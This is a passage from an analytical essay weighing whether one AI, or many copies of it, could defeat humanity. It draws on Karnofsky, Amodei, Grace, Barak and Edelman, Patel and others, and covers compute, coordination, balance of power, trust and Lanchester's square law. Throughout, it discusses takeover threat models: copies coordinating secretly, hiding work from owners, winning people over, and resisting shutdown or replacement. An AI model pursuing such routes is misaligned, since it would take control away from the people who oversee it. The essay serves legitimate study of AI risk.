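| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million workers (range 400,000 to 300 million) |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's compute, end of 2027 | 1 million copies thinking at 50 times human speed |
| Li and Bye | World production of AI hardware, 2025 to 2027 | Working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees |

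Li and Bye's range suggests that Karnofsky's several hundred million copies could arrive years before 2036, though he was counting what one company could run and they are counting what the whole industry could run. A single system with a tenth of that hardware would work as many hours as 14 to 70 million employees, which is the workforce of a large country but a very small share of the world's. More efficient models would raise the count a great deal. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and that they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

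However, the number of hours AIs can work does not alone determine how much they get done. Karnofsky assumes that each copy can do more or less any intellectual task a person can, which is not yet true. When Epoch tested the best models on its own employees' work, every model failed. If a hundred million copies all get stuck at the same point, they achieve little more than one copy would.

His assumption that running a model is far cheaper than training it has held up well, and the trend since 2022 supports his argument. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by that factor while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. So if a model as capable as a human worker appears, the number of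 copies people could afford to run would probably rise very fast over the following years.

Karnofsky also assumes that the training hardware is available to run copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to this assumption in arguments about self-improving AI, because chips that are running copies can't be used to train the next model. The magazine's rough guess is that AI companies would use 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. This is a good objection to the feedback loop in which copies do research that leads to more copies. It matters less in a fight, because the AI could do without a successor for a while. But the chips would still belong to a company that wanted them for other work, and customers would complain if their service stopped.

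### Does a crowd of copies count as one AI?

Karnofsky's argument supports the claim about a single agent only if the copies together are one agent. In that case, a superintelligent system would benefit from having many copies as much as a system of human ability would. If the copies are separate agents, his argument supports a different claim, that a large population of AIs could defeat humanity even though no member of it could do so alone.

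Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Karnofsky's brother-in-law, has popularized the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he uses in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to describe powerful AI. He expects that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear somewhere in the world. He thinks this country would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. Because his geniuses are both numerous and more capable than the best humans, his example combines Karnofsky's argument with Bostrom's and can't show whether numbers alone would be enough.

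A country may not be one agent. Amodei asks about the country's intentions as though it had a single set, but he also says that its inhabitants could have a very wide range of motives. He says the copies could work independently or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks. Real countries act together through governments, laws and armies, but they sometimes have civil wars.

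Copies of one model would have some large advantages over citizens. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that new copies can start with identical weights (the numbers that make up the model) and identical information. They can share code and records of experiments without years of schooling. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, compares AI systems with human organizations. As an organization grows, more of its members pursue their own interests, catching them becomes harder, and each extra layer of management slows the flow of information. Wu thinks the parts of an AI system could share its goals completely, so that none would ever betray the whole.

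Two copies with the same weights can still want conflicting things if their goal refers to whoever has it. If every copy wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, they have no reason to fight, and any one of them would accept being switched off if that led to more paperclips. If every copy instead wants to keep itself running, their goals have the same form, but they become rivals once there are more copies than the chips can run. Identical weights make shared goals more likely but do not guarantee that those goals are compatible. Training copies for particular tasks also changes their weights, so they no longer start out the same.

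The AIs would need reliable coordination as well as shared goals. A copy that acts alone against its owners achieves little and alerts them, so it needs some assurance that the others will act too. Identical copies might get some of that assurance by asking what they would do in another copy's place, but each copy sees only its own tasks, and people can mislead it about the rest. Karnofsky says little about how the AIs would coordinate, except that they would have many options, such as emailing one another. People could discover the plan if they read those emails.

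Adding copies also helps less because the copies are alike. Trammell points out that copies of today's models share their biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Some work also has to happen in sequence. No number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times. Trammell is writing about research rather than conflict, but a takeover would surely need a lot of research, and it would have its own sequences of steps that nobody could skip.

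Trammell expects that further training could eventually make teams of AIs more varied in their thinking than teams of people. That would make the AIs in a team more useful to each other, but it might also make the team less like one agent, since copies that think differently have more to disagree about.

AIs built at different times may also have different goals. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin observes that a model waiting to act might be replaced by a newer model, and would not know whether that model shared its goals. Karnofsky agrees that this could give the AI a deadline. Companies now replace their best models within months, so an AI that planned to win over ten years would have to rely on many successors to continue its work.

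For these reasons, it seems safest to treat "one agent" as a matter of degree. Many copies of one model, running at the same time with a goal that does not refer to themselves, would come close to being one agent. A worldwide alliance of different companies' AIs would not be a single agent in any ordinary sense. In his essay, Karnofsky moves from the first case to the second without noting the difference. This doesn't harm his argument, which is only that people would be in trouble, but the difference matters to whether one AI could win.

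Even if the copies were perfectly united, they would still have to turn access into control. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization over the internet. Nobody could reach those attackers, but the AIs would be in data centres on Earth, running on hardware that people might otherwise use or turn off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, though he thinks a large population of them would probably find some way to protect itself. That is a judgment, and the calculation about copies does not support it.

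### Whether rival AIs would keep one in check

Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that if AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". He thinks people could not then count on the AIs of different companies and governments to restrain each other as rival states do. Without such coordination, anyone trying to take over the world with one AI might face all the others, along with people using AI tools of their own. Karnofsky considers that a reasonable reply to many horror stories about new military technology.

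This reply is correct, but people who rely on a balance of power already accept that it would fail if all the powers allied against a third party. They doubt that the powers would form such an alliance. Karnofsky's essay assumes that they would, so it cannot be evidence for that claim.

Amodei argues that people vary enormously, but AI companies use similar methods to train their models and control their behaviour, so those methods might fail in many systems at once. Most AIs might also derive from very few base models, because training is so expensive. He adds that where attack is easier than defence, a few hostile AIs could do great harm even if most were friendly.

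The first two of these reasons make it more likely that many AIs would turn against people, but not that they would help each other. AIs that go wrong in the same way may still compete, like two burglars who want the same painting. The advantage of attack over defence helps someone who wants to destroy things more than someone who wants to rule, because a ruler has to defend what they have taken against everyone else's attacks.

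Still, AIs might not need to cooperate much. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to takeover would lie in coordination, particularly between AIs at different companies. But he added that if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, people would be in great trouble, especially if the AIs were far more capable than humans. This seems right, because a balance of power protects people only if some of the powers are on their side. If every AI that a government might call on for its defence is also looking for a chance to seize power, the government has no defenders, whether or not those AIs cooperate. It would then be unclear which AI would end up in charge, or whether any single one would.

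The same reasoning about numbers favours humanity if most AIs behave well. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he could imagine a world with plenty of dangerous AIs where safe ones kept them in check by outnumbering them, as law-abiding people do with criminals today. The summary of his 80,000 Hours interview gives his view that having "90% of resources on the side of good" usually wins. Before the danger arrived, people could also run many copies of AIs of about human ability, which might produce millions of person-years of research on making later systems safe within a few months.

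He therefore thinks people could perhaps make takeover nearly impossible while AIs are about as capable as humans, but he expects humanity to be in deep trouble if much more capable systems later oppose it. This position is more hopeful than the title of his 2022 essay suggests, and it depends heavily on how many AIs are on each side.

### How far ahead is the leader?

A single system could escape the balance of power by getting far enough ahead of every rival. In late 2026 no company's public models have such a lead. The top two models on Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, come from different companies. According to Epoch's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates Anthropic's spending would gain on OpenAI's by about a third each year, which is an advantage but too slow a gain to be a runaway lead.

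The leading companies' competitors are also not far behind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, does as well on tests of cyber capabilities as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed one runs only where its owner allows. The gap may be larger than it appears, because a company could have a much better model that it has not released.

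If the number of AIs decides the outcome, though, a lead in hardware matters more than a lead in models, and hardware is less evenly spread. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two countries with equally good models could therefore run very different numbers of copies. But no single AI company is close to having most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of it in 2025, so the rest of the world's AI compute was more than twice what any one of them used. Not all of that would help in a conflict, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

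A modest lead might grow if AIs took over AI research. Trammell shows that this depends on how quickly researchers get better at dividing up the work and recombining the results. If that ability keeps pace with the growing number of AI researchers, progress could accelerate as dramatically as the standard models predict, and a company that automated its research a few months before the others could end up far ahead. If it improves more slowly, the acceleration could be gentler, or progress might settle at a faster but steady pace, which would give rivals time to automate their research too. Nobody has measured this ability well.

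Wu gives several reasons to doubt that a leader would become dominant. The leader might hit a bottleneck while others caught up, or might not know about a rival working in secret. Turning a breakthrough into power also takes time. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and even then it did not control the world. Wu adds that rivals need only enough technology to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the technology needed to dominate everyone.

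Seven years is a long time in AI, and fast-thinking machines might shorten the wait. If copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed, as Amodei supposes, a six-month lead would give them 5 to 50 years of thinking. That could overwhelm people without AI of their own, but a rival whose AIs think just as fast would still be six months behind. Laboratories and factories would not run a hundred times faster for either side.

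## The case that a single agent would lose

Most people who expect a lone AI to lose accept that it could be extremely capable, but doubt that ability alone would give it power over people backed by a whole civilization. Many of them also have in mind an AI less capable than a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Grace, who has written one of the fullest versions of the case, mainly discusses AIs somewhat better than the best humans. She still thinks it is reasonable to worry about catastrophe from AI, but can't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

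### Culture and cooperation

Grace thinks people owe their power mostly to one another. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Fetching a pot of water could take Alice all day, but Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of what Bob has was produced by the intelligence of Alice and everybody who lived between them, not by his own. Bob can also coordinate with others far more easily, through banks, instant messaging and the internet, while Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes.

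An AI as intelligent as one person would, by itself, be no better off than a person alone. Grace estimates that human intelligence without a society achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

Grace argues that even an AI with access to everything society offers, and twice as smart as any person, would not have technology twice as good. It would earn a larger share of the goods that anyone can buy, but a single person adds almost nothing to the world's technology, and an agent twice as smart would still add almost nothing. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann, whose intelligence was legendary, among them. On this view, people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent slightly superhuman weapons are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do.

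Grace allows for exceptions in fields that depend on a few outstanding people. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but not 10, then humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either. The first AI to solve one would be only a little better than the best mathematician, but it would have surpassed all of humanity combined. This has begun to happen. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay against the sceptics, points to AI proofs of results that people had spent years trying to reach. But a takeover would probably be more like the Manhattan Project than a proof, because it would require many different jobs and a lot of heavy equipment.

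The von Neumann example also assumes that the AI adds only one mind's worth of work. Grace accepts that quantity matters. She thinks AIs that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, and that AIs as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. If "several years" means three, the Manhattan Project took about 300,000 person-years. The 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025 could put in that much time in little more than two weeks, if each could do a person's job. But most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran the plants that produced its uranium and plutonium, and digital workers can't do physical work such as construction.

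Most importantly, she concedes that an AI could have a culture too, because it could learn ours. Her best guess is that AI systems would absorb humanity's stock of knowledge more easily than people do and would coordinate better. In that case, they might be even stronger than the usual argument about individual intelligence implies.

She has two reservations. The first is that some knowledge is not on the internet, because people pick it up by copying each other's habits, or because it exists only in the design of something like a factory, whose owner may not be able to explain how it works. This problem would probably be temporary for AIs employed in offices and factories. Her more serious reservation is that what people get from society depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them president, and people might do none of these things for an AI.

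Grace expects that if most power comes from taking part in the economy, AIs will sell their work rather than build up a private stock of inventions, just as households sell their labour rather than develop their own technology. The money would go to the AIs' owners. This seems right about most AIs, although an AI trying to defeat humanity would have good reason to keep its best ideas to itself. But it would have to develop them on its owner's hardware, while its owner expected it to be doing something else.

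### Humans and chimpanzees

Introductions to AI risk often argue that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would dominate humans. The usual example is chimpanzees, which have far less power than we do even though their brains are fairly similar to ours. If a small difference in brains gave humans that much more power, an AI slightly more intelligent than humans might gain a similar advantage over us.

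Grace thinks this gets the cause wrong, since humans without their culture are much like other animals. Some of the differences between human brains and those of other apes may help with communication. If those were the differences that mattered, they don't show that a bit more intelligence would bring another leap. Even if one decisive improvement in thinking separated humans from chimpanzees, AI researchers might not find an equivalent just as their systems pass the human level.

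The computer scientists Barak and Edelman also suggest, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), that humans' skill at passing on knowledge matters more than the difference in intelligence between one human and one chimpanzee. They say the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes is that Newton lived later and had more earlier work to build on. The world economy has grown enormously since the scientific revolution, even though people have the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

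Barak and Edelman offer an explanation from the theory of computing. Very simple computing systems can carry out only some kinds of calculation. Past a certain threshold of complexity, a system becomes "universal", meaning that it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. From then on, it is limited by the resources of the whole system, not the complexity of its parts. Barak and Edelman think humans crossed a similar threshold, and that language, printing and the internet then let people combine their minds. They see no good evidence of a second threshold, which AI would have to cross to be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

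This explanation doesn't account for speed. Two machines can both be universal, yet one may need a century for a calculation that the other finishes in a second. At best, the argument shows that people could eventually work out whatever an AI could, but in a fight they may do so too late.

Defenders of the chimpanzee comparison can also ask why chimpanzees never accumulated a culture like ours. Presumably something about each chimpanzee's brain prevents it, however many chimpanzees there are. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly asks how people developed technology if not through intelligence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, says there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. But it argues that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and that nobody could predict much about Mozart or the tree shrew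 without knowing that.

Both sides are probably partly right. Individual ability made human culture possible, and culture then produced most of humanity's power. So the comparison with chimpanzees suggests that a difference in individual ability can matter enormously if it lets one side accumulate knowledge that the other can't. But it gives little support to the idea that one individual could win. Chimpanzees lost their forests over thousands of years to large human populations with axes and farms, and one unarmed human among chimpanzees would be in danger. Chimpanzees also didn't build humans and never had a way to turn them off.

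### Authority and trust

In a May 2026 essay, "The mistake of conflating intelligence and power", the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people who worry about superintelligence often define it badly. When someone asked him to define intelligence, he called it the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that, by this definition, the American president would be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by the leaders of China and Russia.

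Müller and Cannon cite almost the same definition, and Häggström's reply to them relies on it. Patel objects that this definition basically equates intelligence with power. The claim that the more intelligent side will win is then nearly true by definition, so it is useless as a prediction. If "intelligence" instead means skill with abstract ideas, the claim does predict something, but the most powerful people are not the most skilled with abstract ideas.

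Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people, because their designers made them reward strategic reasoning and left out nearly everything else. He says real power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but companies are mostly training AIs for jobs such as programming, which he thinks have little to do with gaining power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than one AI to outthink everybody.

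People would trust an AI very little at first. Grace points out that people don't understand AI systems well enough to know what they value or how they will behave in a given case. Even an AI with excellent intentions would be a risky employee, because its employer couldn't verify those intentions. Where trust matters, employers might prefer a person using simpler tools, even if the AI did slightly better work.

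*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that powerful people do get as much intelligence as they can. They can't do much to raise their own, so they hire physicists. The essay concludes that power requires intelligence, goals and courage, and that an AI would need no courage and could hire both people and other AIs. The reply partly concedes Patel's point, because the physicists still take orders.

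A better reply is that a single AI can become a group by copying itself. One of Patel's readers observed that a person alone on the savannah is weak compared with a large band. Patel's distinction between an automated firm and a lone schemer may therefore disappear. If every worker in the firm is a copy of one model and all the copies pursue the same goal, the firm is a single agent in the sense used here.

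Copying would give the AI workers and teamwork, but no legitimacy. An army officer would have no more reason to obey a million identical strangers than to obey one. An automated firm would also depend on property and contract laws that human governments enforce, and it would be weaker than those governments until it no longer needed the laws. So a lone AI might gain authority most easily through people who already had some. Patel's argument doesn't rule that out, and Grace can imagine persuasive AIs presenting themselves as a suffering minority and people willingly handing them power.

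### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman think that by the time anyone builds an AI capable of planning a takeover, its human opponents will have powerful AI tools of their own, which people usually overlook when imagining the contest. Barak and Edelman also distinguish AIs that pursue short-term goals from those that pursue long-term ones. Short-term goals lead to a product that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a program that passes its tests or the design of a bridge. Long-term goals, such as conquering the world or leading a company or a country well for a decade, require strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until they have played out.

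Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI could defeat humanity only if somebody built a powerful AI with long-term goals and if, in several important fields, only AIs with long-term goals could be powerful. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument but doubt the second. If the second is false, people could use short-term AIs that are just as good.

To explain why, Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other has AIs in every job. The AI chief executive might choose its strategy the way a chess program decides to sacrifice its queen, after examining more moves and replies than a short explanation could convey. It would beat the human executive only if such strategies worked in business. Barak and Edelman expect them to fail, because the real world is much harder to predict than a game of chess.

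A sophisticated weather model does much better than a simple one for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks over longer forecasts, until both do about as well as quoting the average for the season. This happens because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because doubling ten times multiplies an error by 1,024. If politics behaves at all like this, the later years of a superintelligence's ten-year plan would be largely guesswork.

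Barak and Edelman also doubt that companies could easily train AIs to plan so far ahead. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the reward it receives. Suppose the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The system then reaches the reward with probability

(1 − *p*)^*H*.

If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making an error that ruins the whole task, it succeeds 37% of the time when there are 100 steps. With 1,000 steps it succeeds only 0.004% of the time, so it gets hardly any rewards to learn from. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, which people in the real world generally can't.

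That argument looked stronger in 2022 than it does now. A computer can reset a programming task as easily as a chess game, and the length of software tasks that AIs can complete has been doubling every few months. But nobody can reset a country, and the software tasks AIs can complete would still take a person only hours or days, much less time than a plan lasting years.

Readers made two good objections in the comments under the essay. One was that an AI has to find only a single plan that works, so showing that most elaborate plans fail isn't enough. The other was that scientists and engineers also have long-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it was far from obvious that his approach would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. If good science needs that sort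 of patience, companies will want AIs that can plan over years, which makes the second condition more likely to hold.

AI Futures Project accepts that chance limits how well anyone can predict some things, but sees no reason for that limit to be exactly at the human level. An AI also might not need to predict very far ahead. People win wars by revising their plans as events unfold, and an AI that thought faster could revise its plans more often.

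Unpredictability probably helps humanity overall, because humanity can withstand more bad luck. Governments could lose data centres, elections or even a war to an AI and carry on resisting, while an AI that depended on secrecy might not survive one unlucky discovery.

### Human-computer chess teams

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess played by teams of a person and a computer. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that these teams consistently beat computers playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They add that there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and they presume that the human partner would now be superfluous. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Kasparov still claimed in 2017 that the teams were stronger, although the human partners had become useless by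 about 2013.

The essay treats this as a warning against relying on people with AI tools to stay ahead of AIs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that chess is unusual because computers win at it through speed, while in many other fields chance limits performance and people are already close to that limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology* offers protein structure as a counterexample. Scientists' accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40%, though not because they thought too slowly, when the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

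However, the chess teams lost only their advantage over computers playing alone. Someone who plays every move that Stockfish recommends is exactly as good as Stockfish, and should be an even match for it. Chess therefore shows that people may eventually add nothing to their tools, but it does not show that people with equally good tools would lose. They would lose if their tools were worse, or if they overruled those tools too often.

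People might also lose because they couldn't trust their AI tools. Unlike the chess engine Stockfish, an AI adviser might have an interest in who wins. A general who cannot check its advice must either follow it blindly, which effectively puts the AI in command, or fight at a disadvantage without it. Barak and Edelman hope that people could check the advice, since verifying an answer is usually easier than finding one. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, though it took humanity thousands of years to discover. But while checking works well for proofs and programs, it works much less well for strategies, which by their own account nobody can judge with confidence in advance.

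Grace also thinks that "human level" rises as people's tools improve. An AI artist would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person with the art programs of late 2022. She sees three possible advantages for an AI agent over a person using an equally capable tool. First, there may be no way to build the tool without also creating an agent. Second, an agent can fit every part of its work to its final goal. Third, it can use its abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool, though this matters mostly for quick decisions. For example, someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large investment will take the time to use a calculator.

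If she is right, people with good tools might keep up with an AI in slow work such as science but do badly in rapid exchanges. One of her readers disagrees even about slow work, arguing that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs will be better than a person and an AI, and the person becomes a "third wheel". That is probably true if both AIs are loyal, but when one of them may not be, having a person who can stop it is worth some loss of speed.

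### Power that people can withhold

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue for studying AI's power, not its intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". As *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains, a diagram in the essay compares two views of how people might lose control of AI. On one view, a more capable AI is more or less automatically more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, because institutions and laws affect how much power an AI gets. They expect people to let an AI make consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones.

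Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applies this to AIs that improve themselves. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that became twice as intelligent overnight would still have the same bank balance and legal status. It might be much better at getting round those limits, but it would still have to get round them, and somebody might notice it doing so.

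Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". They count tools as part of human ability, so better AI makes people more capable too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their claim "approximately true by construction". If people get credit for whatever their AI can do, no improvement in AI could put it ahead of them.

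AI Futures Project makes the same complaint by citing a satirical 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* uses the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. Its arguments include that size is hard to define, since a very long snake may weigh less than a person, and that a human standing on a train is in some sense bigger than the train. But a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than a person, and AI Futures Project expects some AIs to be just as plainly more intelligent.

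The critics are right that counting an AI's abilities on the human side doesn't show who would win a conflict, because an AI that is trying to overpower its users has stopped helping them. The fair comparison is between the hostile AI and people with whatever AIs remain on their side. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument when they say that an AI can be very capable and still lack power, because that claim doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence.

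It is unclear whether people would withhold power. AI Futures Project argues that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are misleading. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for chores such as transcribing notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. Both figures are old, and usage has surely grown. But neither group of doctors had given up the final decision, which matters more to this question than how often they asked for advice.

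Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument about the economy is that institutions adopt new technology slowly. That slowness offers less protection against an enemy because, as they write in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change how they work before causing harm. They mean people who misuse AI, but the same would be true of an AI attacking on its own. They think the outcome then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

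They are also confident about controlling AI, even without solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. They call for measures such as audits and monitoring, and say that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AIs are near the human level, but doubts that it would hold against a superintelligence. In ordinary computer security, defenders assume that their own tools won't work against them, and that no attacker will devote a state's resources to a single target. Intelligence agencies can't assume either, so they worry a lot about staff who secretly work for the other side, and a hostile superintelligence could be in the same position as those staff.

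The two sides may be arguing partly about different machines. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with their opponents, they accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if people develop and deploy a strong form of artificial general intelligence within ten years. Their case is good evidence that ability doesn't automatically bring power, but they don't claim it shows that a superintelligence would lose.

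### Would corporations have won already?

Grace tests the standard argument for AI catastrophe by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals people would want. They seek power and can do far more than any individual. If the argument were sound, she suggests, corporations would soon take control of the future from humanity. Most people instead see them as a source of problems that governments and other organized groups can more or less control.

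One possible explanation is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them from inside. Corporations may also be too stupid, or too divided about what they want. Grace argues that anybody who relies on one of these differences has to add it to the argument about AI and show that AIs do differ in that way.

The six premises set out earlier already include one such difference, since they require an AI far better than the best humans at the tasks that matter. A large company can do more work than any person, but its strategy is seldom cleverer than one its cleverest executive could devise. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who thinks that size and ambition are enough, including people who rely on large numbers of human-level AIs, but weaker against Bostrom.

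The history of corporations isn't entirely reassuring, either. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. Removing the company took a stronger power, which Indians did not have on their side.

The most important difference between a company and a superintelligent AI is probably that the company relies on human staff. Its employees can resign, leak its plans or refuse an order, and its managers know this. Copies of one AI that shared a goal might do none of those things. If firms automate as thoroughly as Patel expects, they too will have fewer employees who could refuse.

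## How far intelligence can make up for fewer resources

Bostrom and his critics agree that skill can make up for some lack of resources. They disagree about how much, and about whether more skill eventually stops helping. There has never been a contest between an AI and a civilization, so the evidence comes from military theory, chess, people's careers, a few famous conquests and, most recently, forecasting tournaments.

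### Headroom

An AI can benefit from superior ability only in tasks where it is possible to do better than people. Grace gives examples of tasks with little room for improvement. Good solvers already finish nearly every Rubik's cube, so a machine can't be much more reliable. Forks are perhaps 95% as good as they can be, so a machine that designed them twice as fast as a person could not make each one twice as useful. Some complicated tasks, such as forecasting the weather, also leave little room for improvement.

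AI has more room to outperform people where their methods are clumsy. In arithmetic, for example, people can hold only a few digits in their heads. Grace notices that she seems to use her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics. A mind built for the subject might do much better. AI also has a lot of room to outperform people where the speed of thinking limits the speed of the work. Grace expects that AI could make some sciences extremely fast for a while, but not medicine, where thinking isn't the main thing that takes time.

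In a contest, there is always room to be better than an opponent, but the opponent can improve too. Grace imagines a future in which much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance to advertising, and brilliant AI prosecutors face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, so little changes. A takeover is also a contest, so an AI might have enormous room to outdo people who did not adapt, but much less if they did.

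She guesses there is a lot of room for improvement in the areas that matter, though she doesn't find this obvious. One of her readers replied that an AI wouldn't need much, since a slightly better military tactic can defeat a nation. That is true when the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, but here humanity starts with almost all the resources.

### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how good a small force must be to beat a larger one in open battle. Suppose *x* fighters face *y* opponents, and everybody can shoot at everybody. Each member of the smaller force puts opponents out of action at a rate *a*, and each member of the larger force does so at a rate *b*. Then

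d*x*/d*t* = −*by* and d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*.

While the fighting lasts, these equations keep *ax*² − *by*² constant. The smaller force can destroy the larger one only if that quantity is positive at the start, which means that

*a*/*b* > (*y*/*x*)².

To win, a force outnumbered *N* to 1 needs fighters who are each more than *N*² times as effective as the enemy's. The ratio is squared because the larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people.

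A force outnumbered ten to one must be a hundred times as good, fighter for fighter, to match its opponent, and one outnumbered a thousand to one must be a million times as good. An AI without a body is in a worse position than either, because it starts with no fighters whose quality could make up for their numbers.

By the same equations, if the larger force splits into ten equal groups and the smaller one meets them one after another, the smaller side needs to be only ten times as good, not a hundred. Recruiting helps even more. If four of every ten opponents change sides, the ratio of numbers falls from 10:1 to 6:5, and the smaller side's fighters need to be only 1.44 times as good on average. The argument that a single AI could overcome humanity therefore has to depend less on direct combat than on influence, which could divide people or win them over, and on access to weapons and machines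 that people have already built.

Lanchester's square law is a simple model, and attempts to fit it to real battles have had mixed results. In hand-to-hand fighting in a narrow pass, where only a few people can reach each other, a side outnumbered *N* to 1 needs roughly *N* times the quality rather than *N*². Lanchester's equations also leave out terrain, supplies, surprise and fear, although armies usually flee or surrender long before they are destroyed. They don't suit a weapon that kills a whole city at once, either. These omissions mostly make the square law too pessimistic about small forces, but correcting them wouldn't provide an army to a side without one.

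### One player against many

In 1999 Kasparov, then the top-rated chess player, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined. They voted on each move after four young experts made recommendations. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put so much effort into a game, and later admitted that he had been reading the other side's public message board.

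Both sides of the debate can cite this game. One player beat tens of thousands of people, but most of them would have lost to him quickly on their own, and together they gave him one of the hardest games of his life. The crowd's numbers also gave it no extra pieces, so the game tested whether many people can think as well as one outstanding person, not whether they could overpower him.

Games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, known as odds games, are a better test. David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, beat the chess program Komodo when it started without one of its knights. His *Knight Slays Dragon* describes how the closed position in the last game removed the tactics and, with them, any chance Komodo had of using its strengths.

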